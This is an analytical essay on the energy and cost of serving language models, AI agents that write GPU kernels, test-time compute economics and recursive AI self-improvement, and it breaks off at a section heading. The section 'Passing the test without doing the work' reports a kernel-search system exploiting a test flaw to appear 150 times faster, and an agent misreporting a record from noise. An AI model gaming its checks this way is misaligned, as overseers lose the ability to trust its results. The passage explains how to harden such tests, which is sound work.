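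Mistral, a French AI company, published a peer-reviewed life-cycle assessment of its Mistral Large 2 model. According to Elsworth and colleagues, producing a 400-token answer emits 1.14 grams of CO₂ equivalent and consumes 45 milliliters of water. The carbon figure is 38 times Google's, but the difference is weak evidence about engineering, partly because a life-cycle assessment counts more than electricity. Even if all of Mistral's emissions came from electricity, they would correspond to 3.3 Wh at Google's grid-based emissions rate and 12 Wh at its market-based rate.

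### Measurements on open models

Tests on open models can vary one cause at a time. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (Chung, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduced a suite for measuring energy under realistic serving conditions. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to 46 models, counting only GPU energy.

| Change | Effect on energy per token |
|---|---|
| Larger batches | Up to 3 to 5 times less |
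| Mixture of experts (30B parameters, 3B active) instead of a dense 32B model | 3.6 times less |
| B200 instead of H100, at the same speed limit | 35% less at the median, ranging from 82% less to 53% more |
| 8-bit instead of 16-bit, batches of 8 to 16 | 30% more at the median |
| 8-bit instead of 16-bit, batches of 65 to 256 | 11% less at the median |

Multiplying the favorable results gives a factor of about 18 to 31, so a drop nearly as large as Google's looks possible for a service that starts with a dense model, small batches and older chips. However, gains from separate tests often don't multiply in practice.

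The results for 8-bit arithmetic also show why a list of techniques is a poor guide to how much each one contributed. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic increased energy use in small batches, because the extra conversions used more energy than the faster arithmetic saved. It reduced energy use only in large batches.

### Reasoning and agents

The energy used by a median chat prompt is a poor guide to the energy used by reasoning. Chung and colleagues ran Qwen 3 32B on one B200 and measured 95 joules (0.026 Wh) per chat answer and 2,192 joules (0.61 Wh) per reasoning answer, or 23 times as much. The reasoning answers had 11 times as many tokens, and each token took 2.1 times as much energy because longer caches limited the batch to 128 requests instead of 512.

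A small share of long queries can use most of the energy while barely changing the median. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a long reasoning query uses 3.91 Wh. They also estimate that a service handling a billion ordinary queries a day uses 0.7 gigawatt-hours daily. That is more than twice the median energy per query multiplied by a billion, because some ordinary queries are also long, and idle machines and networks add to the total. If a tenth of the queries were long reasoning queries, the total would rise to 1.7 gigawatt-hours, and that tenth would use over 60% of it.

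The 2026 figures for agents come from people outside the companies. In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analyzed eight weeks of his own logs from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens. He estimates that each prompt used about 150 Wh, with a range of 60 to 290, roughly 600 times the energy of a median chat prompt. He is a heavy user, and his median session used about 600 Wh, compared with another user's estimate of 41 Wh.

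Hausfather had exact token counts but no energy data, because Anthropic publishes none per prompt or per token. About 96% of his tokens were cached context that the agent reread. He assumed that a cached token uses 10% as much energy as a new input token, the same ratio as in Anthropic's price list. His energy estimate therefore depends partly on prices, although an energy measure should be unaffected by profit margins.

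On that assumption, prefix caching cut the energy for his input about 7.5-fold. His bounds of 1% and 25% would give factors of 22 and 3.6. A median based on short chats would leave out most of this saving from serving software.

Batching may matter even more. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports that an agent working through tasks one at a time on Blackwell GPUs used 63 times as much energy per output token as a fully loaded service. Contexts grew with each turn, and the GPU sat idle while the agent waited for its tools. A provider with many customers can process other requests during those waits, so the 63-fold difference shouldn't apply to a busy service. In the same study, raising the load from 1 to 16 requests per second made continuous batching 3.2 times as efficient.

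Other recent estimates don't reveal a provider's software either. Epoch AI's guide *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives about 0.6 Wh for a message to a free chatbot, but that includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* covers chat and coding agents by matching each closed model to open ones with similar observed performance. This method can't show whether a closed model is efficient because of its size, chips or kernels.

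### How much of the 33 could be serving?

Google's split doesn't show how much of the fall in energy per query came from serving. If the factor of 1.4 is the only gain from serving, serving accounts for 10% of the fall on a logarithmic scale, and even that assumes that growing traffic didn't produce the gain. The published figures are equally consistent with kernels, batching and speculative decoding having also supplied a factor of 3 within the factor of 23, which would raise serving's share to 41%.

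DeepSeek's production data better indicate how much serving can affect energy use. Its service used an average of 226.75 servers to generate 168 billion output tokens in a day. Under Oviedo and colleagues' typical assumptions about server power and overhead, that comes to about 0.08 Wh per 300 output tokens, including prefill. Their estimate for DeepSeek R1, based on benchmark throughput from ten H100s, is 0.63 Wh for a typical query of that length, almost eight times as much.

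Both cases use nearly the same model and similar chips, so most of the gap probably comes from DeepSeek's large batches, its groups of up to 144 GPUs and its prefix cache. However, DeepSeek didn't publish its power use, and its prompts may have differed. The factor of eight compares two ways of running a model at about the same time, so it isn't a yearly rate of improvement. To show a yearly rate, Google would have to publish the energy per token of one unchanged model on the same chips in both years.

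## What would automating kernel and serving work add?

AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests programs, has supplied some of Google's kernel and scheduling code since at least the spring of 2024. Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia now use AI agents for similar work. Automation could make tokens cheaper by finding faster software than engineers would have written, or by finding the same software sooner, though finding it sooner saves little over the life of a chip.

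### The search loop

Nearly all of these systems run the same loop:

1. A language model writes a candidate kernel, usually by changing an earlier one.
2. A compiler turns it into code for the chip. If that fails, the error message goes back to the model.
3. A test program runs the candidate on sample inputs and compares its outputs with those of a trusted, slower version.
4. If the outputs match, the program times the candidate against the current best.
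5. The model revises its code, using the timings and a profile that shows what the chip was waiting for.

Kernels suit this kind of search because a program can check their correctness and speed, so the search can run for days without a person judging the results.

The systems differ in how they choose what to revise. AlphaEvolve keeps a database of earlier programs and picks promising ones as starting points. Meta's KernelEvolve arranges its candidates in a tree, so it can return to an earlier branch after a dead end. *AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lets a single coding agent decide what to read, change and test.

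Over seven days, AVO tried more than 500 ideas for attention on Nvidia's B200 and kept 40 versions. One change was to how the kernel divides registers, the fastest storage on the chip, among groups of threads. AVO's kernel had followed FlashAttention-4 in giving most of them to the threads that compute softmax. The profile showed that these threads had more registers than they needed, while the threads that rescale the output had too few and were using slower memory. Moving a few registers from the first group to the second raised throughput by 2.1% when every token attends to every other, but made no measurable difference when tokens attend only to earlier ones, as they do in a language model.

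### Gains in production

A large speedup in one kernel can produce a much smaller speedup in the whole system. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that its AI system found a better way to split a large matrix multiplication in Gemini into smaller ones. This made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, the kernel must have taken about 5% of the training time.

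AlphaEvolve also made a FlashAttention kernel up to 32.5% faster, but Google DeepMind does not report the speedup for a whole model. In the worked example, a gain of that size would speed up prefill by less than 2% for an 8,192-token prompt and by about 16% for a 131,072-token prompt.

In the third result, AlphaEvolve found a simple rule for Borg, the system that assigns work to machines in Google's data centers. The rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average. The total is very large and includes work unrelated to language models. By May 2026, Google's chip designers were using AlphaEvolve regularly, and it had taken two days to find better rules for what to keep in a cache, a job that had previously taken people months. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) doesn't report how much money these rules save.

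Meta's gains are much larger. Meta (2026) reports that KernelEvolve raised the inference throughput of one advertising model by over 60% on Nvidia GPUs, which would cut the chip cost of each prediction by about 38%. It also raised the training throughput of an advertising model by over 25% on MTIA, Meta's own chip. But ad-ranking models differ a lot from language models. *KernelEvolve* (2025), the accompanying research paper, counts over 200 operations just for preparing their input data. Chipmakers' libraries don't cover most such operations, so Meta probably had more to gain than a company whose chips spend most of their time on attention and large matrix multiplications.

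OpenAI's results bear most directly on the price of a token. The company says that its GPT-5.6 Sol model rewrote its production kernels and helps engineers analyze traffic and test new ways of spreading requests over GPUs. According to *GPT-5.6 Sol Rewrote Its Own Inference Stack* (Vaughan, 2026), OpenAI reports that the new kernels cut serving costs by 20% and that a draft model Sol redesigned through hundreds of experiments made token generation at least 15% more efficient. An earlier model, GPT-5.5, had analyzed weeks of traffic and written load-balancing rules that raised token-generation speed by over 20%, according to *I would say, like, I think the last two years have been*, a newsletter issue from Natural 20.

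If all three gains were in throughput and multiplied together, OpenAI would get about 1.7 times as many tokens from the same chips. I think this estimate is generous because the figures are the company's own, they may measure different things, and they don't show what OpenAI's engineers would have achieved in the same months without the models.

The gain can be tiny on a mature public engine. *Kernel-Smith* (2026) describes an AI-written kernel, now part of SGLang, that prepares the bookkeeping data attention needs before a decode step. The kernel cut latency in full serving runs by less than 1%.

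### From kernel benchmarks to whole models

Benchmark scores for AI-written kernels are often far higher than these production gains. *FastKernels* (2026) tested how much of the kernels' speedup remains when they run in a whole model. Speedups of up to 6.6 times for the kernels became at most 1.25 times for the whole model. If both maximums came from the same model, the original kernels had taken about 24% of its running time. Only 20% of the winning sets of kernels ran correctly without changes. Claude Code also scored higher than KDA, a specialized kernel agent, when the kernels were tested alone, but KDA apparently did three times as well as Claude Code once the kernels had to work in a whole model.

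A weak baseline can also inflate a score. *Ask, Don't Equip* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents KernelSeek, a coding agent that wrote attention kernels for Nvidia's H200 and B200 GPUs. The table shows KernelSeek's average speedups and AVO's best speedups over two baselines. The fastest available kernel is often the one in Nvidia's cuDNN library.

| Kernel | Speedup over FlashAttention | Speedup over a stronger baseline |
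|---|---|---|
| KernelSeek on H200 | 1.16 times (version 3) | 1.10 times (fastest available) |
| KernelSeek on B200 | 1.46 times (version 4) | 1.07 times (fastest available) |
| AVO on B200, best case | 1.11 times (version 4) | 1.04 times (cuDNN) |

On eight B200 test cases taken from production models, KernelSeek's kernels were only 2% faster than the fastest available ones. AVO's were at most 3.5% faster than cuDNN's, which would speed up prefill in the worked example by about 0.2% at 8,192 tokens and 2% at 131,072.

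An operator can do better than a new kernel's average result by using the kernel only where it is fastest. KernelSeek's B200 kernel matched or beat every other kernel in 63 of 124 cases. *FlashInfer-Bench* (2026) automates the choice by putting the fastest verified kernel into SGLang or vLLM without changing the engine's code. It doesn't yet cover kernels that move data between GPUs, which matter a great deal for large mixture-of-experts models.

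Agents tend to speed up kernels more when engineers have done less to optimize them. For one kind of linear attention, AVO's code was up to 4.1 times as fast as a public library. Its mixture-of-experts kernel was 1.6 times as fast as the reference version, and *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports a speedup of 1.71 times for another agent in a contest with a similar baseline. For 4-bit matrix multiplication, AVO's average speedup was only 1.1 times.

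### Passing the test without doing the work

The loop favors any code that scores well on its test, including code that exploits a mistake in the test. In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced that its "AI CUDA Engineer" had made common operations 10 to 100 times as fast as in PyTorch. Within days, outside engineers found that one kernel, listed as about 150 times as fast, was about three times slower.

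The flaw was that the test computed the correct answer first and then ran the candidate kernel, which could receive the same memory for its output. A kernel that did almost none of the work could leave the correct answer in place and pass. Sakana acknowledged that its system had exploited the flaw and withdrew the claims. A search like this can select such a kernel without any instruction to cheat, because the fastest of hundreds of candidates is likely to be one that skips the work.

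Preventing this particular error is simple. The test can fill the output memory with meaningless numbers before each run, use new random inputs every time, and run where the agent can't change it. Other errors need broader checks:

- The test has to cover the cases that real services use. An early KernelSeek kernel passed all 40 of its tests. When a person asked whether they covered everything the operation had to do, the agent switched to a fuller set of 58 and the kernel failed six, some with outputs off by a factor of over 100.
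- Timings have to be repeated on new runs. An earlier agent by Oliaro and colleagues measured the same code 54 times and declared it a new record because one measurement happened to come out high.
- The kernel has to run inside a serving engine, where the engineers can compare the generated text token by token with that of the old kernel.

Even a correct kernel may be fast only under test conditions. One of KernelSeek's fast paths requires the blocks of the KV cache to lie next to each other in memory. PagedAttention scatters them, so that part of the gain may not carry over to a busy server.

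### Do agents still need experts?

In its account of TileRT, SemiAnalysis argues that agents speed up tuning within known templates, but that new kinds of transformation still need an expert. TileRT's design also makes the tuning loop less effective, because it runs as a single kernel and ordinary profilers, which show a timeline of separate kernels, provide less information about it.

The best evidence for this view is a comparison by Oliaro and colleagues. They first built an agent that worked without human guidance and gave it profiler summaries, technical documentation and 16 hand-written optimization strategies. After about 45 hours it had reached half the speed of FlashAttention-3, and 98 further attempts brought no improvement beyond noise. Every later candidate was a small edit of the same design.

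KernelSeek had fewer aids, but a person sent it short messages, many of them questions. On the same 26 tests it averaged 1.13 times the speed of FlashAttention-3. The agent had claimed it could go no faster, but a question led it to measure the time spent outside the kernel, and it found an unnecessary step that took 2 to 5 microseconds in every call. Removing that step raised the average from 1.02 to 1.13.

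The people wrote no kernel code, but they knew when to doubt the agent, which is a large part of an expert's skill. The comparison is also less reliable than it looks, because each agent ran only once and KernelSeek had already worked on a related kernel for two days.

But agents have also done well without human help. AVO ran on its own for a week and beat cuDNN. At a kernel contest held with the MLSys 2026 conference, SyFI (2026), a research group at the University of Washington, entered two agents for a linear-attention kernel. The agent that worked alone came first, ahead of the one that people had guided.

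SemiAnalysis's distinction still seems about right to me. AVO had the source code of FlashAttention-4 to learn from, and the contest agent started from a working PyTorch version of a known algorithm. Neither came up with an idea on the scale of PagedAttention or the running softmax, which changed what every engine could do.

Automating the design of whole serving systems is at an earlier stage. SyFI's VibeServe uses several agents to build one from scratch, including the scheduler and KV cache management. *Autopoiesis* (2026) proposes a serving system that keeps revising its own policies as conditions change. Scheduling rules are harder to test than kernels, whose output is either right or wrong, because a rule that worked well on last month's traffic may do badly on next month's.

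### Two limits on the gain

Suppose that a mature set of kernels already reaches 70% of the speed that the chip's arithmetic or memory bandwidth allows. Perfect kernels would then raise throughput by a factor of at most

*1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43*

and cut the cost of a token by at most 30%. No search can do better without changing the number of bits or the design of the model.

The figure of 70% is reasonable for prefill. *AutoKernel* (2026) lists 50% to 73% of peak for the second version of FlashAttention on the A100 and 85% for the third on the H100. Other tasks are much closer to the limit or much further from it:

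| Task | Share of the limit reached | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Decode attention on an A100, best case | 94% | 1.06 times |
| FlashAttention-3 on an H100 | 85% | 1.18 times |
| FlashAttention-4 on a B200 | 71% | 1.41 times |
| TileRT with one user on eight B200s | about 33% | about 3 times |

The last row shows that the limit of 1.43 doesn't hold for very fast service, where chips spend most of their time waiting. The limit may also be too low for unusual operations that nobody has tuned. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) measures how much faster kernels could still get. It scores solutions to 235 kernel problems from 124 AI models by how close they come to the hardware limit, rather than by their speedup over older code. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has used these problems to test a multi-agent system.

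The second limit concerns time. Suppose new software raises a chip's throughput to 2.7 times its launch level, close to the best six-month MLPerf gain for DeepSeek R1. Suppose also that engineers take six months to reach that level, agents take one month, and throughput rises steadily in both cases.

With engineers, throughput averages 1.85 times its launch level over the first six months, so the chip produces 6 × 1.85 = 11.1 months' worth of output at its launch speed. With agents, it produces 1.85 months' worth in the first month and 5 × 2.7 = 13.5 in the next five, for a total of 15.35, or 38% more.

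After six months, both chips run at 2.7 and the lead stops growing. It stays at

*(2.7 − 1) ÷ 2 × 5 months saved = 4.25 months of launch output*

Over four years, the chip tuned by engineers produces 124.5 months' worth of output, so the agents add only 3.4%.

Even that estimate relies on an unusually large software gain. Llama 3.1 405B's offline throughput rose by a factor of only 1.21 over the same MLPerf rounds. With that smaller gain, faster tuning adds 8% over six months and 0.9% over four years.

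If agents reached 2.7 in one month and then found perfect kernels for a stack at 70% of the limit, the chip would produce about 1.5 times as much over four years. This one-time gain would equal about four months of the roughly threefold yearly progress that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to all technical causes except hardware.

### What would raise the limits

Tuning starts over with each new chip or new kind of model, and so does the agents' advantage. The table uses the example's assumptions and changes only how often this happens.

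| Time between restarts | Extra output from faster tuning |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 38% |
| 12 months | 16% |
| 24 months | 7% |
| 48 months | 3.4% |

Meta is near the top of this table, with four generations of MTIA planned in two years. *KernelEvolve* reports that hardware generations are usually 12 to 18 months apart and that each kernel takes 2 to 8 weeks of expert work on each platform. At that rate, one engineer would need between 23 and 92 years to write 200 kernels for three kinds of chip. But a new model that mostly reuses familiar operations, as the dense Llama models do, requires little new kernel work.

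The gain is larger for a fast-growing fleet because a larger share of its chips is new. Suppose a company buys a new generation every year and keeps each chip for four years. If it buys the same number each year, the gain is 3.4%, as before. If it doubles its purchases every year, more than half of its chips are in their first year and the gain is about 8%. If each generation also produces twice as many tokens per chip as the last, the gain is about 11%. These figures assume that all the chips arrive on launch day. In practice, deliveries take months, and chips that arrive late can use software that engineers have already tuned.

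Besides saving time, agents can provide tuned kernels for neglected hardware that might otherwise have none. A single operation missing on Meta's MTIA chip can force the company to prepare a model's data on separate servers, which raised 99th-percentile latency from 61 to 97 milliseconds in one production model. No public language model has trained on code for MTIA, but KernelEvolve can write it by looking up Meta's internal manuals. Huawei's Ascend chips are another example. *ForgeKernel* (2026) reports that its agent ranked first on public leaderboards for three Ascend chips in October 2026, though the rankings don't measure how much cheaper the chips became to use.

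For language models, automating kernel work may help most on AMD's chips, because missing kernels were much of what limited the MI355X. If agents could write such kernels within weeks of a chip's release, operators might save more from the resulting pressure on Nvidia's prices than from the kernels themselves.

The limit of 1.43 would not apply to redesigning a model together with its kernels, because it was calculated for a fixed amount of work per token. A redesign can reduce that work by storing fewer bits, reading less of the cache or drafting more tokens per pass. GPT-5.6 Sol's new draft model is a small example. Its development was convenient to automate because a bad draft model can't make the answers worse.

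A search over designs for the main model has no such safeguard. Each candidate needs training, which takes far longer than timing a kernel. The agent then has to judge whether the new model is as good as the old one. Benchmark scores are much weaker evidence of this than matching outputs are of a kernel's correctness.

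## What would cheaper inference buy in longer reasoning and more AI researchers?

A company that halves its cost per token can do the same work for half the money, or spend the savings on longer reasoning, more AI agents or faster ones. But doubling the tokens rarely doubles the result. Longer reasoning tends to raise a test score by a fixed amount for each doubling of computation, and extra agents duplicate each other's work or wait for something else that research needs.

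### Why a doubling buys a fixed step

Test-time compute is computation spent on improving an answer while the model runs. Its simplest form is repeated sampling, in which the model attempts a problem k times and a program picks out a correct answer if there is one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

*chance of at least one correct answer = 1 − (1 − p)^k*

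Suppose a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt, p, ranges from 0.01% to 100% across a test, and the problems are spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale. Then as many problems have a p between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%.

| Attempts per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11% |
| 10 | 32% |
| 100 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 80% |
| 10,000 | 98% |

Over the middle of this range, each doubling of attempts adds about 7 percentage points, because the model solves another equally large group of harder problems. Halving the cost of inference therefore adds about 7 points on the same budget, and a tenfold fall adds 24. Doubling the score from 32% to 64% takes 20 times as many attempts. The curve flattens at the end because few unsolved problems remain. It can flatten much earlier on a real test, which usually includes some problems that a model would never solve.

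No similar derivation exists for longer reasoning, but measured scores often follow the same pattern over a limited range. In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on its visual puzzles. The model scored 75.7% with 6 attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, which took 172 times as much computation, so it gained about 1.6 points per doubling of computation. At the larger setting, halving the price of a token would have saved a great deal of money, but spending the savings on more attempts would have raised the score very little.

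A better model performs better at every level of test-time compute, so a weaker model can match it, up to a point, by using more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) derives an exchange rate from a 2023 study by Epoch AI. One point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, is worth about 16% to 35% more inference compute at that rate. Doubling inference compute would then be worth 2.3 to 4.6 points, while doubling training compute adds about 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the exchange rate is out of date and comes from two studies with different tasks, so it is only a rough guide to current reasoning models.

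### Reasoning, repeated sampling and search

Repeated sampling works best when a program can check the answer. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues gave an open DeepSeek model up to 250 attempts at each software repair in a set. It solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, a gain of about 5 percentage points per doubling of attempts. But these scores count a repair as solved if any attempt passed the tests. On tasks without such tests, where the answer was chosen by majority vote or with a scoring model, results stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

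Adding more votes to majority voting doesn't help when the model's most common answer is wrong. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 50% of the time, more attempts make the wrong answer more likely to win.

Longer reasoning lets a model notice a mistake, go back and build on what it has already worked out. Independent attempts can't do this, because each starts from nothing. But one long answer costs more to serve than several short ones with the same number of tokens, because the chip has to store and reread a longer cache. For the 70-billion-parameter model of the worked example, with short prompts and requests at all stages of completion, the difference is large:

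| How 128,000 tokens are spent | Average context | Cost | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer of 128,000 tokens | 64,000 | $0.23 | 47 minutes |
| 16 answers of 8,000 tokens, run together | 4,000 | $0.014 | 3 minutes |

The short answers are 16 times cheaper here, so they can be much less useful per token than the long one and still be better value, provided there is a way to identify which short answer is right. Architectures that shrink the cache would narrow this cost gap, so they especially favor long reasoning.

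Search combines the two approaches. A system writes several possible next steps, scores them, and continues only from the best. Suppose a proof takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time. A complete attempt succeeds 2.8% of the time, so the model needs about 35 attempts on average. With a perfect check after every step, it would repeat only the failed steps and finish after about 14 steps on average, using as many tokens as 1.4 complete attempts.

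Few problems have a perfect check for each step. When the check is imperfect, a longer search is more likely to find a wrong step that passes, much as kernel-writing agents have found kernels that exploit a flaw in the test. Cheaper inference therefore helps most in fields such as programming and formal mathematics, where checking is easy and reliable.

### How many agents fit on a fixed fleet?

The chip in the worked example can run 64 requests at once with 8,192 tokens of context each, but only four coding agents with 140,000 tokens each, because each agent's cache takes about 23 GB. A fleet of 10,000 such chips could run 640,000 of the shorter requests or 40,000 agents at once for $30,000 an hour.

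The table shows how different improvements affect the fleet of agents, assuming that speculative decoding yields two tokens per pass after accounting for drafting overhead and that the draft model takes up no memory.

| Change | Agents on 10,000 chips | Tokens per second for each | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40,000 | 49 | 2.0 million |
| Speculative decoding | 40,000 | 99 | 4.0 million |
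| Cache half the size | 90,000 | 46 | 4.2 million |
| Weights in 4 bits instead of 8 | 60,000 | 46 | 2.8 million |

Speculative decoding doubles the throughput without adding a single agent, because memory sets the number of agents and was already full. Halving the cache has nearly the same effect on total output but gives more agents at about the same speed. (The number more than doubles because the chip had some memory left over that was too small for a fifth full-size cache.)

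Agents also spend time waiting for tools, such as a program that runs tests. If agents wait half the time, a serving system could move a waiting agent's cache off the chip and let another agent use the space, so the same fleet could support up to 80,000 agents. Loading 23 GB would take about half a second at the peak speed of DeepSeek's disk cache, so moving the cache would help only when the wait is longer than about a second.

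Epoch AI has tried to turn tokens into human workers. It estimated that OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens a day around the autumn of 2025, and divided this by the tokens that match a person's workday in two ways:

- People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in eight hours. This gives about 80 million workers.
- GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million for a workday. This gives 2.4 to 24 million workers.

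Epoch AI combined the two to estimate 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate applies only to tasks the models can do, so it doesn't mean OpenAI could replace 7 million employees. If the number of tokens per task stayed fixed, doubling the fleet's throughput would double the estimate.

By the estimate based on software tasks, an agent that writes 49 tokens a second around the clock does between half a day and five days of a person's work every day. If the model were as capable as GPT-5, the 40,000 agents in the example would do the work of roughly 21,000 to 210,000 people on those tasks.

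### What do more researchers add?

Ten times as many researchers rarely make discoveries ten times as fast. Economists often write the relation as

*new discoveries per year = researchers^λ × (a term for how hard discoveries have become)*

where λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work or compete for the same few promising ideas. With λ = 0.4, doubling the number of researchers gives 2^0.4, or 1.32 times the output. Ten times as many give 2.5 times the output.

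Copies of one AI model may duplicate more work than people do, because they share the same training and tend to have similar ideas. But they can also easily share everything they learn. An exponent that economists have estimated for human scientists may therefore be too high or too low for AI agents.

Exponents like 0.4 can also be estimated from companies' budgets. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company chooses its inputs to get the most research for its money, a 1% increase in one input should raise research effort by about 1% times that input's share of spending. The exponent for agents is therefore 0.4 if running them takes 40% of the research budget, and 0.1 if it takes 10%. At 0.1, doubling the number of agents raises research effort by only 7%. This exponent measures how much other inputs limit the agents' contribution. Duplicated work is a separate effect that also lowers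 the return to copies.

A third source is researchers' judgment of how many times faster labor would have to be to double the pace of AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates about 5 times, and attributes an estimate of about 8 times to the model of the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Anthropic's estimate was roughly 40 times, about ten times the productivity gain its employees reported in the spring of 2026.

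| Source | Speedup of labor that doubles progress | Implied exponent | Progress if labor is twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 5 times | 0.43 | 1.35 times |
| AI Futures Project | 8 times | 0.33 | 1.26 times |
| Anthropic | 40 times | 0.19 | 1.14 times |

The exponents in the table depend on a simple power law, which possibly none of these groups would accept over such a wide range. They also apply to faster researchers, not to more researchers. A faster researcher can act on each result before starting the next experiment, while parallel researchers have to start before they know each other's results. In the fleet example, speculative decoding may therefore be more useful for research than the smaller cache, even though each roughly doubles the number of tokens.

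### Do experiments limit the gain?

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and adding more agents doesn't add chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and the final training of released models took 10%. People disagree about how far good thinking can replace experiments.

A standard formula for combining two inputs makes the disagreement precise:

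*research output = (0.4 × labor^ρ + 0.6 × experiments^ρ)^(1/ρ)*

Both inputs start at 1. The exponent ρ equals (σ − 1) ÷ σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is below 1, each input is of little use without the other. If σ is above 1, labor can largely replace experiments. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the power law with an exponent of 0.4. The table holds compute for experiments fixed.

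| Increase in AI labor | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.25 times | 1.32 times | 1.36 times |
| 10 times | 1.6 times | 2.5 times | 3.5 times |
| 700 times | 1.7 times | 14 times | 125 times |

The last row compares Epoch AI's 7 million digital workers with its estimate of about 10,000 employees at all the leading AI companies. At that scale, the result depends almost entirely on the disputed value of σ, but σ hardly matters for a doubling, which is closer to what a good year of serving work might add on the same chips. A company could also respond to cheaper agents by moving some of their chips to experiments, which would raise the 1.25 in the σ = 0.5 column to about 1.28.

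Tom Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, doubt that experiments would hold progress back for long. Davidson argues that abundant AI researchers could plan experiments more carefully, run them on smaller models, stop them early and make them more efficient. He also objects to using a low σ from other industries, because it implies that even unlimited numbers of brilliant researchers would barely speed up the field. In 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that fully automated AI research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one.

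*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, depicts very fast progress despite limits from compute and diminishing returns. At one point, an AI company runs the equivalent of 50,000 top programmers at 30 times human speed, yet algorithmic progress becomes only 4 times as fast. Much larger gains come later, when the AI systems also surpass people at choosing what to research. *AI 2027* therefore implies that running many copies isn't enough if the copies lack judgment.

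One argument for a tighter limit is that many algorithmic improvements have helped mainly at large scale, according to evidence cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Researchers would therefore have to keep adding training compute to benefit from such improvements. An idea that works only in a large model also can't be tested properly in a small one. AI agents might also make the easy improvements first and then run out of them.

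Whitfill and Wu, two of Cunningham's coauthors, used data on past spending and changes in relative prices to estimate how easily labor and experiment compute can substitute for each other, but their results were inconclusive. Epoch AI has called for experiments. A company could give randomly chosen teams more researchers or more chips and compare their progress, though Cunningham and colleagues note that this would be expensive. Using AI labor in place of people would be cheaper, and the cheapest option would be to ask managers how much faster their teams would work with twice as many researchers or twice as many chips.

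### Can AI progress sustain its own acceleration?

More AI researchers could produce better models, which would do more research. Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists whose lead author works at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, ask when this loop would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or chips. In a simplified form, their condition is

*return to research × research effort per point of capability × capability points from better algorithms > 1*

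They set the first term at 1, because research effort and the efficiency of training algorithms had both been growing about threefold a year. The last term is about 6.5 ECI points for each 2.7-fold improvement in efficiency (one unit of ln(efficiency)). For the middle term, each additional ECI point must then raise research effort by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

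Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been around 9% per index point. The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. If productivity rose fourfold over the same period, as Anthropic's employees reported in a survey, the return was ln 4 ÷ 16, or about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, because people tend to misjudge how much AI helps them and research involves more than labor. They also think the return is rising, so they don't rule out it passing 15% soon.

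In their formulas, the middle term equals inference's share of research spending multiplied by a number between 0.15 and 0.3, which comes from the exchange rate between better models and more inference. For that term to reach 15%, inference would have to make up at least half of research spending if the number is 0.3, and essentially all of it if the number is 0.15. Even the 9% estimate would require a share of 30% to 60%. Cunningham and colleagues think the share is still low, so either the productivity gain is much smaller than employees say or the old exchange rate undervalues better models.

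A loop below the threshold still amplifies outside improvements. At 9%, its strength is about 0.6, and it would eventually multiply their effect by 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or 2.5, on a logarithmic scale. Suppose better serving software doubles the output of a company's research agents. If the agents account for 10% of research spending, the company's algorithms would eventually become about 7% more efficient without the loop and 19% with it. If the agents account for 40%, the gain would be 32% without the loop and 100% with it. In either case, the doubling causes a one-time rise in efficiency, and the growth rate later returns to what it was.

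Kernel work alone is a poor candidate for a sustained loop because its possible gains are limited. In such areas, Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to produce "growth spurts" that end when the rest of the process becomes the bottleneck.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes AI self-improvement with a number like the reproduction number of an epidemic. The number compares the strength of feedback with the rate at which further progress becomes harder. When it is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in the next generation of models. A company could pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, and progress can be fast while the number is below 1, for example because spending on chips is growing. Faster progress is therefore not enough to tell whether self-improvement is sustaining itself.

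### What 30,000 agents have done for Anthropic

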